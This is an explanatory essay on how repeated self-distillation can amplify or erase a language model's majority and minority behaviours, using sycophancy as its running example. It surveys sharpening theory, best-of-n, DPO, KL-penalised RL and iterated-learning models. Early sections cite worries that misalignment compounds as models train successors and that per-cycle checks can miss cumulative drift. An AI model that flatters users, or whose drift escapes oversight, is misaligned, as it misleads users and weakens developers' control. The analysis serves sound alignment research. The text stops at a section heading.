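# What repeated self-distillation does to a language model's majority and minority behaviours

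## Training a model on its own outputs, and what counts as sharpening

Self-distillation means training a language model on text that the same model wrote. A developer gives the model a set of prompts, collects its replies, perhaps discards most of them, and trains the model on the rest. The developer can then repeat the procedure on the resulting model, and each repetition is called a round. Researchers disagree about what many rounds do to a model's behaviour. A model may start with a slight tendency towards sycophancy (telling users that they are right when they are wrong) or towards one style of reasoning. Over enough rounds, it could come to show the favoured behaviour almost every time and lose the rarer ones, or the mix could stay roughly the same.

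### Why alignment researchers ask

Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, care about self-distillation because models now help make the data that trains later models. Quintin Pope describes this worry in his research agenda, *Supervising AIs improving AIs*. He assumes that a model gets most of its behaviour from its data and rather little from its architecture, so an AI that prepares training data shapes its successor, which in turn shapes the next one.

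Pope's example is a model that cleans up a body of human-written text. The model has a small bias against some demographic group, and part of its job is to delete passages it judges factually implausible. It deletes a few too many favourable passages about the group and keeps a few too many hostile ones. The next model learns from the result, becomes more biased, and would filter more harshly. Pope thinks the same could happen to any mildly held preference or belief, and to writing style. He proposes a mechanism but doesn't measure the size of its effect. The argument also depends heavily on the deletion step. If a model only copied text and never chose what to keep, something else would have to make the bias grow.

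Recent statements of the concern are just as tentative. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors". They also raise the possibility that the models will turn out to be aligned well enough to help. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for self-improving systems, adds that people might miss the growth because each cycle can pass its checks even when the changes over many cycles add up to a large departure. Reading the training data may not help either, if traits can pass through text that never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute.

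Anthropic has disclosed that it trains Claude models partly on model-written data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that some of the synthetic training data came from Anthropic models not on the market, and its model report of October 2 (2026) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reports heavy in-house use of that model for coding and data generation, and counts sycophancy as a form of misalignment where training directly reinforces it. The Opus 5 summary does not give the share of such data, and "other models" need not mean the direct predecessor. So there is good evidence that developers train later models on the outputs of earlier ones, but much less that any frontier developer runs the tight, repeated loop that the theory describes. *Evolutionary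 Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from self-improving systems, cites studies in which backdoors survived later safety training, but notes that these studies do not necessarily show that risk accumulates.

### How a model's probabilities become text

A language model takes in some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

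$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a user falsely claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Given this same prompt many times, the model agrees with the user in 60% of its replies and corrects the user in 40%. A model that always agreed about geography and always corrected errors in arithmetic might also average 60% agreement over a test set, but it would already behave the same way every time on each prompt, so the majority behaviour's share could not grow.

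A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into text. Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Sampling with a temperature, written $T$, first raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If agreement and correction depended on a single token at 60/40, a temperature of 0.5 would change the split to 69/31, and a temperature of 2 would change it to 55/45. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature goes to zero. It always picks the most probable token, so this model would agree in every reply.

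Truncation removes the least likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With three tokens at 60%, 35% and 5%, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third and rescales the others to about 63% and 37%. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.

These settings don't change the model itself, so a user who switches back to plain sampling gets the 40% of corrections back. Once someone trains the model on text generated with these settings, switching back no longer restores that 40%.

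### One round, step by step

The simplest sort of round keeps everything. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, took about 10,000 programming problems and drew one solution to each from the model, with a chosen temperature and truncation. They threw out empty replies and one-line stubs, and checked nothing for correctness. Then they ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights so as to raise the probability of the collected text, token by token. The quantity that SFT minimises is

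$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

averaged over the collected responses. There is no reward and no notion of a bad answer in it. The model learns to imitate the transcript, including whatever the decoder did to the transcript.

At some points in a program, such as just after "if n ==", only one continuation is right, and the remaining probability is spread over a tail of distractors. Zhang and colleagues call these points locks. At other points, which they call forks, several continuations can work equally well. For example, a function might open with a loop or a recursive call. Truncated samples contain few distractors, so training on them makes distractors less likely, while a high temperature keeps several good options likely. One setting they tried, a temperature of 2 with a top-k of 10, evens out the probabilities of the likely tokens and removes the unlikely ones. A self-distillation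 loop that keeps all of its outputs can therefore still filter tokens during sampling.

"Self-distillation" also refers to a set-up in which one model is both teacher and student, as in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026). The teacher sees extra context, such as an instruction or a user's feedback, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing that context. The student writes the practice texts in the on-policy version, and the teacher writes them in the off-policy version. The updated student then becomes the next teacher. Because the extra context can move the model in a direction it did not already favour, this experiment differs from one that tests what a model's own lean does without added context.

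### The choices that define a loop

Developers who do not keep every response usually select by score. In best-of-$n$, the developer draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the model agrees in 60% of its responses and corrects in the other 40%, $n = 2$, and agreement always scores higher. A correction is kept only if both draws are corrections, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so 84% of the training set is agreement. The score may come from a person or a program that checks answers, or from the model alone, as a self-reward. A self-reward can be, for example, the probability the model gives to the response or the model's verdict when asked to judge it.

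Loops also differ in which weights each round starts from. In a reinitialised loop, every round trains the original model on the newest data, so changes can pass from one round to the next only through the text. In a continued loop, each round trains the weights from the previous round, so small changes can accumulate in the weights even if a single batch of samples would barely show them. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of loop in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*.

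Then there is the training method. SFT imitates. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares: each training example is a pair of responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. DPO raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a reference model by means of the margin

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]$$

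where $y^{+}$ is the chosen response and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. Training pushes the margin up. With a large $\beta$, a small change in the model already produces a large margin, so the model stays near the reference. With a small $\beta$ it has to travel further.

In Roe and colleagues' main DPO loop, the chosen responses came from the previous round's model and the rejected ones from the original model. Unlike SFT data, these pairs therefore push the model away from the original and towards whatever the previous round's model does differently. The reference in each round was the checkpoint that round started from, so in the continued version the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but not its total distance from the original model.

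Reinforcement learning, the remaining common method, has the model generate responses and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The model then maximises its average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference. The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0, the 60% lean towards agreement becomes 80% with $\beta = 1$ and 62% with $\beta = 10$. With $\beta = 0.1$, corrections almost disappear.

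### What counts as sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, formally define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it gives a higher self-reward. A fully sharpened model would answer each prompt with the response that has the highest self-reward. In their main theoretical case, the self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before training.

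A model needs training to produce its own most likely response because that response can be hard to find. Scoring a given response is easy, but finding the most likely one among all possible responses is intractable in the worst case (NP-hard). Huang and colleagues treat greedy and low-temperature decoding as rough, token-by-token substitutes for that search. Best-of-n followed by SFT does the search during training, so the trained model gives high-scoring responses directly.

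This definition applies to responses, meaning exact texts, whereas a behaviour such as sycophancy is a class of many texts with a property in common. The most probable response therefore may not show the majority behaviour. Suppose the model in the Great Wall example agrees with the user 60% of the time, split evenly over ten wordings, and corrects the user the other 40% of the time, always with the same sentence. Agreement is the majority behaviour, but the correction is the most probable single response, because each wording of agreement has a probability of only 6%. A perfect search for the most probable response would return the correction, and the majority behaviour would disappear. Greedy decoding could miss the correction. If the first token determines whether the reply agrees, greedy decoding would take the 60% branch and end on a response with a probability of 6%.

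Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a 60/40 split has 0.97, and a 99/1 split has 0.08. Entropy over the two behaviours would therefore drop sharply if a loop took the model from 60/40 to 99/1.

Entropy over exact responses is a poorer guide to changes in behaviour. The model with ten ways of agreeing and one way of correcting has an entropy of about 2.96 bits. If training reduces the ten wordings to one, the entropy drops to 0.97 bits, but the model still agrees 60% of the time, so it has become more repetitive but no more sycophantic. Conversely, its agreement could go from a plain "yes" to lavish praise of the user's insight, in as many different wordings as before. Roe and colleagues therefore measured the strength of a trait separately from the spread of the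 outputs. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the trait's strength in each response from 1 to 100, and they used a "branching factor" to measure the spread.

Over many rounds, the 60% lean can rise towards 100% (amplification), hold near 60% (maintenance), or shrink (decay). A small change doesn't show which is happening, because every round trains on a finite sample. If a model agrees exactly 60% of the time, a sample of 100 replies will often contain 55 or 65 that agree. This random movement is called sampling drift. To avoid mistaking noise in their scores for amplification, Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification only if the trait score was at least 15 points above its starting value at some round from the fourth onwards. Four accounts of self-training give conflicting predictions for the same 60/40 start.

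## The case that self-training drives a model toward its most likely response

On one account, the 60/40 model ends up giving a single response almost every time. If each round trains a model on those of its own responses that it scores highest, those responses become more common and easier to find in the next round. Huang and colleagues analyse a single round mathematically. They were studying capability, and wanted to explain how a model's answers can improve without outside feedback.

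### Better answers without new information

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that a model can't create information it doesn't already contain by training on text it wrote itself. Huang and colleagues accept this and argue that the gain from self-training is computational. A model may give a correct proof a higher probability than any other single response and still almost never write it, because most of the probability is spread over a huge number of alternatives. In what they call amortization, training on best-of-n responses does the search in advance, so that a single draw from the new model does about as well as the best of many from the old one.

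Self-training improves a model's answers only if its most likely responses also tend to be good. It strengthens a behavioural tendency whether or not the behaviour is good, so if the model's most likely response is a polite falsehood, that falsehood becomes more common.

### What a sharpened model is, and two ways to get one

Let $y^{\star}(x)$ be the response to prompt $x$ that has the highest probability under the original model (or the set of such responses, if there are ties). Huang and colleagues define a new model $\hat\pi$ as $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if

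$$\Pr_{x}\left[\hat\pi(y^{\star}(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\right] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

For example, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the new model must give the original model's top response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. Even a $\delta$ just under one half is useful, because greedy decoding is certain to produce any response with more than half the probability, but can miss a top response with less.

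They analyse two ways of getting there. One is best-of-n followed by supervised fine-tuning, with the log-probability under the original model as the score. The other is reinforcement learning with the log-probability as reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. With this reward, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the exact solution is just $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$, so

$$\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

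A $\beta$ of 1 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. A $\beta$ of 0.1 raises each probability to the eleventh power before rescaling. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely response approaches one.

The methods treat a slight lead very differently. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, whereas the power formula also depends on how far apart their probabilities are. If a model has two possible responses, at 50.1% and 49.9%, best-of-4 discards the less likely one unless all four draws produce it, so the leader makes up about 94% of the training set. The power formula with an exponent of 2 raises the leader's share only to 50.2%.

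For this reason, Huang and colleagues need an extra assumption, which they call a margin condition, for the reinforcement learning method. The most likely response must be at least $1+\gamma$ times as likely as any other, and the number of samples their guarantee requires grows with $1/\gamma^2$. For a 60/40 split, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $1/\gamma^2$ is 4. For a 50.1/49.9 split, $1/\gamma^2$ is about 62,000. A developer who selects by best-of-n could therefore turn a barely measurable preference into a strong one within a round, while one who uses a moderate KL penalty would hardly change it.

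### How hard the top response is to find

Neither method can teach a model to give a response that never turns up in the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this difficulty with a coverage coefficient, which averages over prompts the inverse probability of the top response:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{\star}(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the top response has a probability of 60% on every prompt, the coefficient is 1.7. But if the top response is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Roughly one in 750 batches of fifty draws would contain it.

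They prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can get around this by sampling responses and reading off their likelihoods. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that training can choose from, and $C$ a bound on the coverage coefficient of those models. The total number of samples must then be at least of the order of

$$\frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^{2}\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

Best-of-n with fine-tuning comes close to this limit when $\delta$ is constant. A reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores unusual responses can do better, but only if the set of models has extra structure to exploit.

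In practice, a best-of-50 round on long responses doesn't reach $y^{\star}$, because it trains the model on the most likely of only fifty sampled responses. Those selected are more likely than average but may be far less likely than $y^{\star}$. The theory is more informative about the direction in which repeated rounds move the model than about how soon it reaches $y^{\star}$.

### What one round did in experiments

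Before any training, Huang and colleagues sampled fifty responses to each prompt and selected the one with the highest log-probability. They tested this on seven models (four from Microsoft's Phi family, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5) and six tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles, and college questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For every model on every task, the selected responses were more accurate than ordinary samples.

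Greedy decoding is a tougher comparison, and best-of-50 beat it in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and task. Best-of-50 raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH, the harder mathematics set, by 26% relative to greedy decoding, but lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by 12% and Llama's in biology by 15%. Llama's 127% gain in physics mostly reflects a poor starting point, since its greedy accuracy must have been below 45% to rise that much. Huang and colleagues attribute some of the losses to models too weak for their likelihoods to be a good guide to correctness, and others to the selection favouring short responses, which have higher likelihoods but leave no room to reason step by step.

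They then ran one round of fine-tuning on four combinations of model and task that had looked promising. Ordinary samples from the trained Phi-3.5-Mini beat the original model's greedy accuracy by 19% on MATH, 12% on the logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B gained 9% (± 6) on MATH, after spending about 90% of its training recovering from an initial drop. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. More relevant here, the average log-likelihood of the responses rose in all four cases, which shows that training moves a model towards responses it already gave high probability.

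Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reached the same distribution without any training. They sampled responses with probability proportional to the model's own probability raised to a power $\alpha$. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so they used a Markov chain method that repeatedly rewrites the text from a random point onwards and accepts or rejects the new version according to the relative likelihoods. This nearly matched reinforcement learning with verified answers on several reasoning tests and beat it on some. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, pointed out that this "power distribution" is exactly the optimum in Huang and colleagues' reinforcement learning problem, with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$.

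They also used the power sampler with $\alpha = 4$, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of one third, to draw responses to 500 mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then fine-tuned the same model on those responses. On 500 separate test problems, the accuracy of ordinary samples rose from 51% to 64%, compared with 71% for the power sampler. The average log-likelihood per token, measured under the original model, rose from −0.316 to −0.089, compared with −0.077 for the sampler. One round of fine-tuning therefore reproduced nearly all of the sampler's gain in likelihood but only about two thirds of its gain in accuracy.

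As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a network with random weights. Likelihood rose, but accuracy stayed at zero. Likelihood can rise whether or not accuracy does, since the change in accuracy depends on how correctness and likelihood vary together. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) similarly found that accurate sampling from the power distribution helps only when the model is already fairly good at the task, and that best-of-n often works just as well.

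### From one round to many

Huang and colleagues analyse only a single sharpening step. The derivation below, which is not theirs, applies their exact solution repeatedly to the simplest case, a model with two possible responses whose probabilities are 60% and 40%.

After $t$ rounds, the distribution is the original one raised to some exponent $a_t$ and rescaled. The ratio between the two responses starts at 1.5 and becomes $1.5^{a_t}$. How the exponent changes depends on which model's log-probabilities serve as the reward and which model the KL penalty is measured against.

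If both are always the latest model, each round raises the current probabilities to the power $1+1/\beta$, so after $t$ rounds the exponent on the original probabilities is $a_t = (1+1/\beta)^t$. With $\beta = 1$, the exponent doubles every round, and the leading response goes from 60% to 69%, 84%, 96% and then 99.8%. People who worry about self-training have this kind of runaway in mind.

If the original model, $\pi_0$, keeps supplying the reward while the reference moves along with training, each round multiplies the current distribution by the same factor, $\pi_0^{1/\beta}$. The exponents therefore add instead of multiplying, giving $a_t = 1 + t/\beta$. The leading response's probability still approaches 100%, but more slowly. With $\beta = 1$, it is 88% after four rounds.

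If the reward comes from the latest model and the reference stays at the original, the exponent follows the recursion $a_{t+1} = 1 + a_t/\beta$. For any $\beta$ above 1, it settles at $\beta/(\beta-1)$. A $\beta$ of 2 gives an exponent of 2 and raises the most likely response's share to 69%, while a $\beta$ of 10 raises it to only 61%. With $\beta$ at 1 or below, the pull back to the original model is too weak to stop the exponent from growing, and the share goes to 100%. If both the reward and the reference stay with the original model, every round solves the same problem, so rounds after the first change nothing.

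For $\beta = 2$, the four arrangements start out identical and then separate:

| What updates between rounds | Exponent after $t$ rounds | Share after 1 round | After 2 | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and reference | $1.5^t$ | 65% | 71% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Reference only | $1 + t/2$ | 65% | 69% | 77% | 92% |
| Reward only | $2 - 2^{-t}$ | 65% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| Neither | $1.5$ | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

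So whether a lean becomes near-certain can depend on whether the penalty is measured against the original model or the last checkpoint. Roe and colleagues' continued DPO loop, for instance, used the checkpoint that each round started from. An experimenter who stops after one round would see no difference between the two.

Best-of-n has no penalty to limit the shift toward the most likely response. With best-of-4 by likelihood, a 40% response is selected only if all four draws produce it, which happens 2.6% of the time, so one round raises the more likely response from 60% to 97.4%. After a second round, with samples and scores from the new model, the other response has a probability of less than one in a million.

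*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) analyses loops of this kind using the gap between the average uncertainty of the model's responses (the "solver") and that of the best-of-n responses the model itself selects (the "verifier"). This gap shrinks as the loop proceeds. In the two-response example, with selection by likelihood and uncertainty measured as average negative log-probability, it is 0.15 at the start, 0.09 after one round of best-of-4 and practically zero after two. By then the typical response and the selected response are the same, so selection no longer changes the model. The gap is also zero for a model split exactly 50/50, since both responses score the same.

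### What theory and experiments say about later rounds

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to many rounds for the case in which reward and reference both update. They conclude that repetition rescues a model that starts out unsure of itself. Their measure of being unsure, $\kappa_t$, is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient, recomputed for the current model in each round. Their main theorem bounds the fraction of prompts on which the final model, after $T$ rounds with $m$ pairs of responses each, fails to give its own top response a probability above $1-\delta$:

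$$\Pr_{x}\left[\pi_T(y_T^{\star}(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\right] \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{m}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{mc})^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the top response has on any prompt in any round. The term containing $\kappa_0$, which reflects the starting point, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues take this to mean that the influence of a poor start disappears, and describe this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

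The theorem supports much less than that. Because $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The term that fades is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so more rounds can at most halve the bound. An unsure starting model still weakens the guarantee because it makes $c$ small. The theorem also requires a very small $\beta$, at most about $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 10,000 pairs per round, that is around 0.01, which gives an exponent of about 101 in a single exact round. That one round would bring the 60/40 model close to certainty.

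Raising the response probabilities to a power greater than one never changes their order, so the exact process doesn't remove a bias toward the response that was most likely at the start. That response is still the most likely at the end. The theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident in it, but not that the response is a good one.

An experiment on a real network supports the same conclusion. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a self-reward for low entropy. On 22 of them, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong throughout, and training only made the model more confident. On the other three, the greedy answer flipped. In two of these, it was wrong at first, but the highest-scoring sample was usually correct, and training changed the greedy answer to match that sample.

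*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) offers some evidence that scores may level off quickly after one round. Its method trains a model towards its own power distribution, using samples that the model generates during training. For the untrained model, choosing among sixteen candidates added 12.4 points. The trained model gained 11.6 of those points with a single generation, and running the sampler on it added only 1.6 more. The distribution can keep narrowing even after scores level off. In the two-response example at $\beta = 1$, the fourth round adds less than 4 percentage points to the leading response's probability but cuts the other's from 3.8% to 0.15%.

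The derivation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training moves only part of the way there, so the actual numbers would rise more slowly. The derivation also treats every prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them, so sharpening on one question can shift the answer to another. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models this coupling for a related reward, the model's own majority vote, and derives a size threshold for collapse. Finally, the derivation requires a score. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) shows that if a loop keeps every response and samples from the model's exact probabilities, the expected update is zero, so the sharpening argument does not apply.

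### The likeliest response may not belong to the majority behaviour

The example of two single responses also leaves out a difficulty that matters more for alignment than any of these. Sharpening acts on exact texts, and in the Great Wall example with ten ways of agreeing, the most likely text belonged to the minority behaviour, so the majority would shrink at a rate we can calculate from the exponents.

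Suppose the model again agrees with a false claim 60% of the time, but in 60 different phrasings with a probability of 1% each. It corrects the claim 40% of the time, in 4 phrasings of 10% each. One round at $\beta = 1$ squares each phrasing's probability and then rescales. The agreeing phrasings together get a weight of 60 × 0.01² = 0.006, and the corrections get 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, so after rescaling, agreement falls from 60% to 13%. If reward and reference both update, a second round reduces it to 0.15%. Best-of-4 by likelihood has much the same effect. Every correction is more likely than any agreeing response, so an agreeing response gets into the training set only if all four draws agree with the claim, which happens 13% of the time.

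The sycophantic majority has nearly disappeared, as expected from the theory. When all the phrasings within each behaviour are equally likely, the behaviour whose individual phrasings are more likely gains share. Starting from a 60/40 split, agreement therefore grows only if it has fewer than 1.5 times as many phrasings as correction.

Karan and Du give a similar example with two-token sequences. One opening token has a probability of 40% and a single continuation. The other has a probability of 50%, split evenly between two continuations. (The published figures add up to 90%, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Squaring the probabilities of whole sequences gives the openings weights of 0.160 and 0.125, so the less likely opening now has the larger weight. Lowering the temperature to square the token probabilities instead gives 0.160 and 0.250, which keeps the more likely opening ahead.

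Two common ways of making a model's output more predictable can therefore push a behaviour in opposite directions. In the example with 64 phrasings, suppose the first token settles whether the reply agrees. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 then raises agreement to 69%, while squaring the probabilities of whole responses lowers it to 13%. With the same starting weights and the same exponent, a developer would get a more sycophantic model by training on the first set of samples and a much less sycophantic one by training on the second.

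Tomihari and Sato prove the general rule. It uses the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, which for $k$ equally likely continuations is simply $\log k$. Let $a$ and $b$ be two possible next tokens, and let $H_\alpha(a)$ and $H_\alpha(b)$ be the Rényi entropies of everything that might follow each of them. Then

$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ over } b \text{ under the power distribution}}{\text{odds of } a \text{ over } b \text{ under temperature } 1/\alpha} = \exp\left[(1-\alpha)\,(H_\alpha(a)-H_\alpha(b))\right]$$

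With 60 continuations after agreement, 4 after correction and $\alpha = 2$, the right-hand side is 4/60, or 1/15. The temperature gives odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of agreement. Multiplying these odds by 1/15 gives 0.15 to 1, which is the 13% probability of agreement found earlier. A rule that uses only the next token's probabilities cannot make this adjustment, because the adjustment depends on everything the model might write afterwards.

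How often the two methods disagree on real behaviours is an open question. In Tomihari and Sato's experiments, both raised the untrained model's accuracy on a mathematics test, from 51% with ordinary sampling to 68% with low temperature and 71% with power sampling. But a mathematics problem has one right answer, and none of these experiments measured how often a model agreed with its user.

Length may matter more than the number of phrasings, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. If each token has a probability of 80%, a 10-token reply is about 800 times as likely as a 40-token one. "Yes, that's right" is shorter than an explanation of why the Great Wall can't be seen from the Moon, so selection by raw likelihood could favour agreement because of its length alone. Huang and colleagues traced the losses mentioned earlier to short responses, and *How Far Can Unsupervised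 RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that rewarding a response's probability made the model confident and overly brief. The paper suggests that dividing by length would probably reduce the problem. When Huang and colleagues scored responses by log-probability per token, the gains in accuracy were generally larger than with the raw score.

Sharpening can also make some of a model's rare behaviours more common. Researchers often measure the variety of a model's attempts by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* reports that pass@k falls as the exponent rises, as expected if the model keeps returning to the same few responses, but that a mild exponent of 1.5 raised it. The paper attributes this increase to correct lines of reasoning that the base model seldom samples and that a little sharpening makes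 more frequent.

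## The case from iterated learning that small prior biases grow across generations

A second account, iterated learning, concerns general rules that cover many texts, such as "agree with the user", whereas sharpening acts on particular texts. It comes from research on how human languages evolve, where it helps explain how a weak preference in how people learn can become a nearly universal feature of languages. If language models behave like the learners in this research, a slight bias towards a rule could grow over generations, even if nobody scores the responses.

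### A chain of learners

In iterated learning, each learner learns from examples that the previous learner produced. The first learner sees some sentences, forms a hypothesis about the language they came from, and uses it to produce sentences for the second learner, who does the same for the third. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior probability $P(h)$ for every hypothesis $h$, and after seeing data $d$ holds the posterior probability

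$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Griffiths and Kalish interpret the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. The prior need not be innate or consciously held. For a language model, it would cover anything in earlier training that makes one rule easier to learn than another.

Bayes' rule gives the learner a posterior but doesn't say which hypothesis to act on. One option is to sample, so that a hypothesis with a posterior of 70% gets chosen seven times in ten. For learners who do this, Griffiths and Kalish prove that the long-run probability of each hypothesis is simply its prior. Suppose that the hypotheses of one generation already follow the prior. The data they produce then have the distribution $P(d) = \sum_j P(d \mid j)P(j)$, and the next generation chooses $h$ with probability

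$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

The distribution therefore stays the same. If learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other, the chain reaches this distribution from every starting point, and the amount of data affects only how fast it gets there.

This result was puzzling because the amount of data each learner saw had affected which languages emerged in earlier simulations, as *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017) points out. But learners can also choose the single most probable hypothesis, in which case the amount of data matters. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) showed in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that, with such learners, cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universals. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* (2016) adds that the strength of a learner's bias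 may be unrelated to how strongly it shows in the world's languages.

### How a 60% prior becomes 95%

Suppose every model in a chain follows one of two rules. Under rule A, it agrees with the user in 90% of its replies and, because of noise, corrects the user in the other 10%. Under rule B, the figures are reversed. The prior is 60% for A and 40% for B, and each model learns from two of its predecessor's replies.

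A model following rule A gives two agreeing replies 81% of the time, one agreeing reply and one correction 18% of the time, and two corrections 1% of the time. A learner that picks the most probable rule chooses A after two agreeing replies. One reply of each kind fits both rules equally well, so the learner chooses A because the prior favours it by 1.5 to 1. Two corrections are 81 times as likely under B as under A, which outweighs the prior, so the learner chooses B.

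A chain at A therefore moves to B with a probability of 1% per generation, while a chain at B moves to A with a probability of 19%. In equilibrium the two flows balance, and A's share is

$$\frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.01} = 95\%$$

The prior only breaks ties in this calculation, so any prior for A from 51% up to about 98.8% also leads to 95%. At about 98.8%, the learner would start to choose A even after two corrections. Griffiths and Kalish also found that a wide range of priors gave the same equilibrium in their own example with two languages.

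Sampling learners who see one reply of each kind choose A only 60% of the time. Their chains move from A to B with probability 8.8% and from B to A with probability 13.3%, so A's long-run share is also 60%.

The 95% is the probability that a model late in the chain follows rule A. A model that follows A still corrects the user in 10% of its replies, so the overall rate of agreement rises from 58% under the prior to 86%. If the first model has a 60% probability of following A, that probability rises gradually, to 67% after one generation, 84% after five and 91% after ten.

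The result also depends heavily on how many replies each learner sees:

| Replies seen per generation | Long-run share of A if learners pick the most probable rule | Long-run share of A if learners sample | Generations needed to cover half the distance, if learners pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 3 |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 3 |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 12 |
| 4 | 93% | 60% | 12 |
| 10 | 92% | 60% | about 390 |

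With one or three replies there are no ties, and any majority in the data outweighs a prior this weak, so the learners copy whichever rule the data favour and the bias disappears. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) likewise warn in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* that the relationship between learners' biases and the structure of languages is not straightforward, although weak biases can have strong effects as they accumulate.

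The last column is relevant to language models because they usually train on thousands of responses per round. With that much data, a learner would almost never confuse two rules as different as these, so the chain would keep its starting rule for an extremely long time. It would switch sooner between rules that are harder to tell apart.

### Applying the theory to language models

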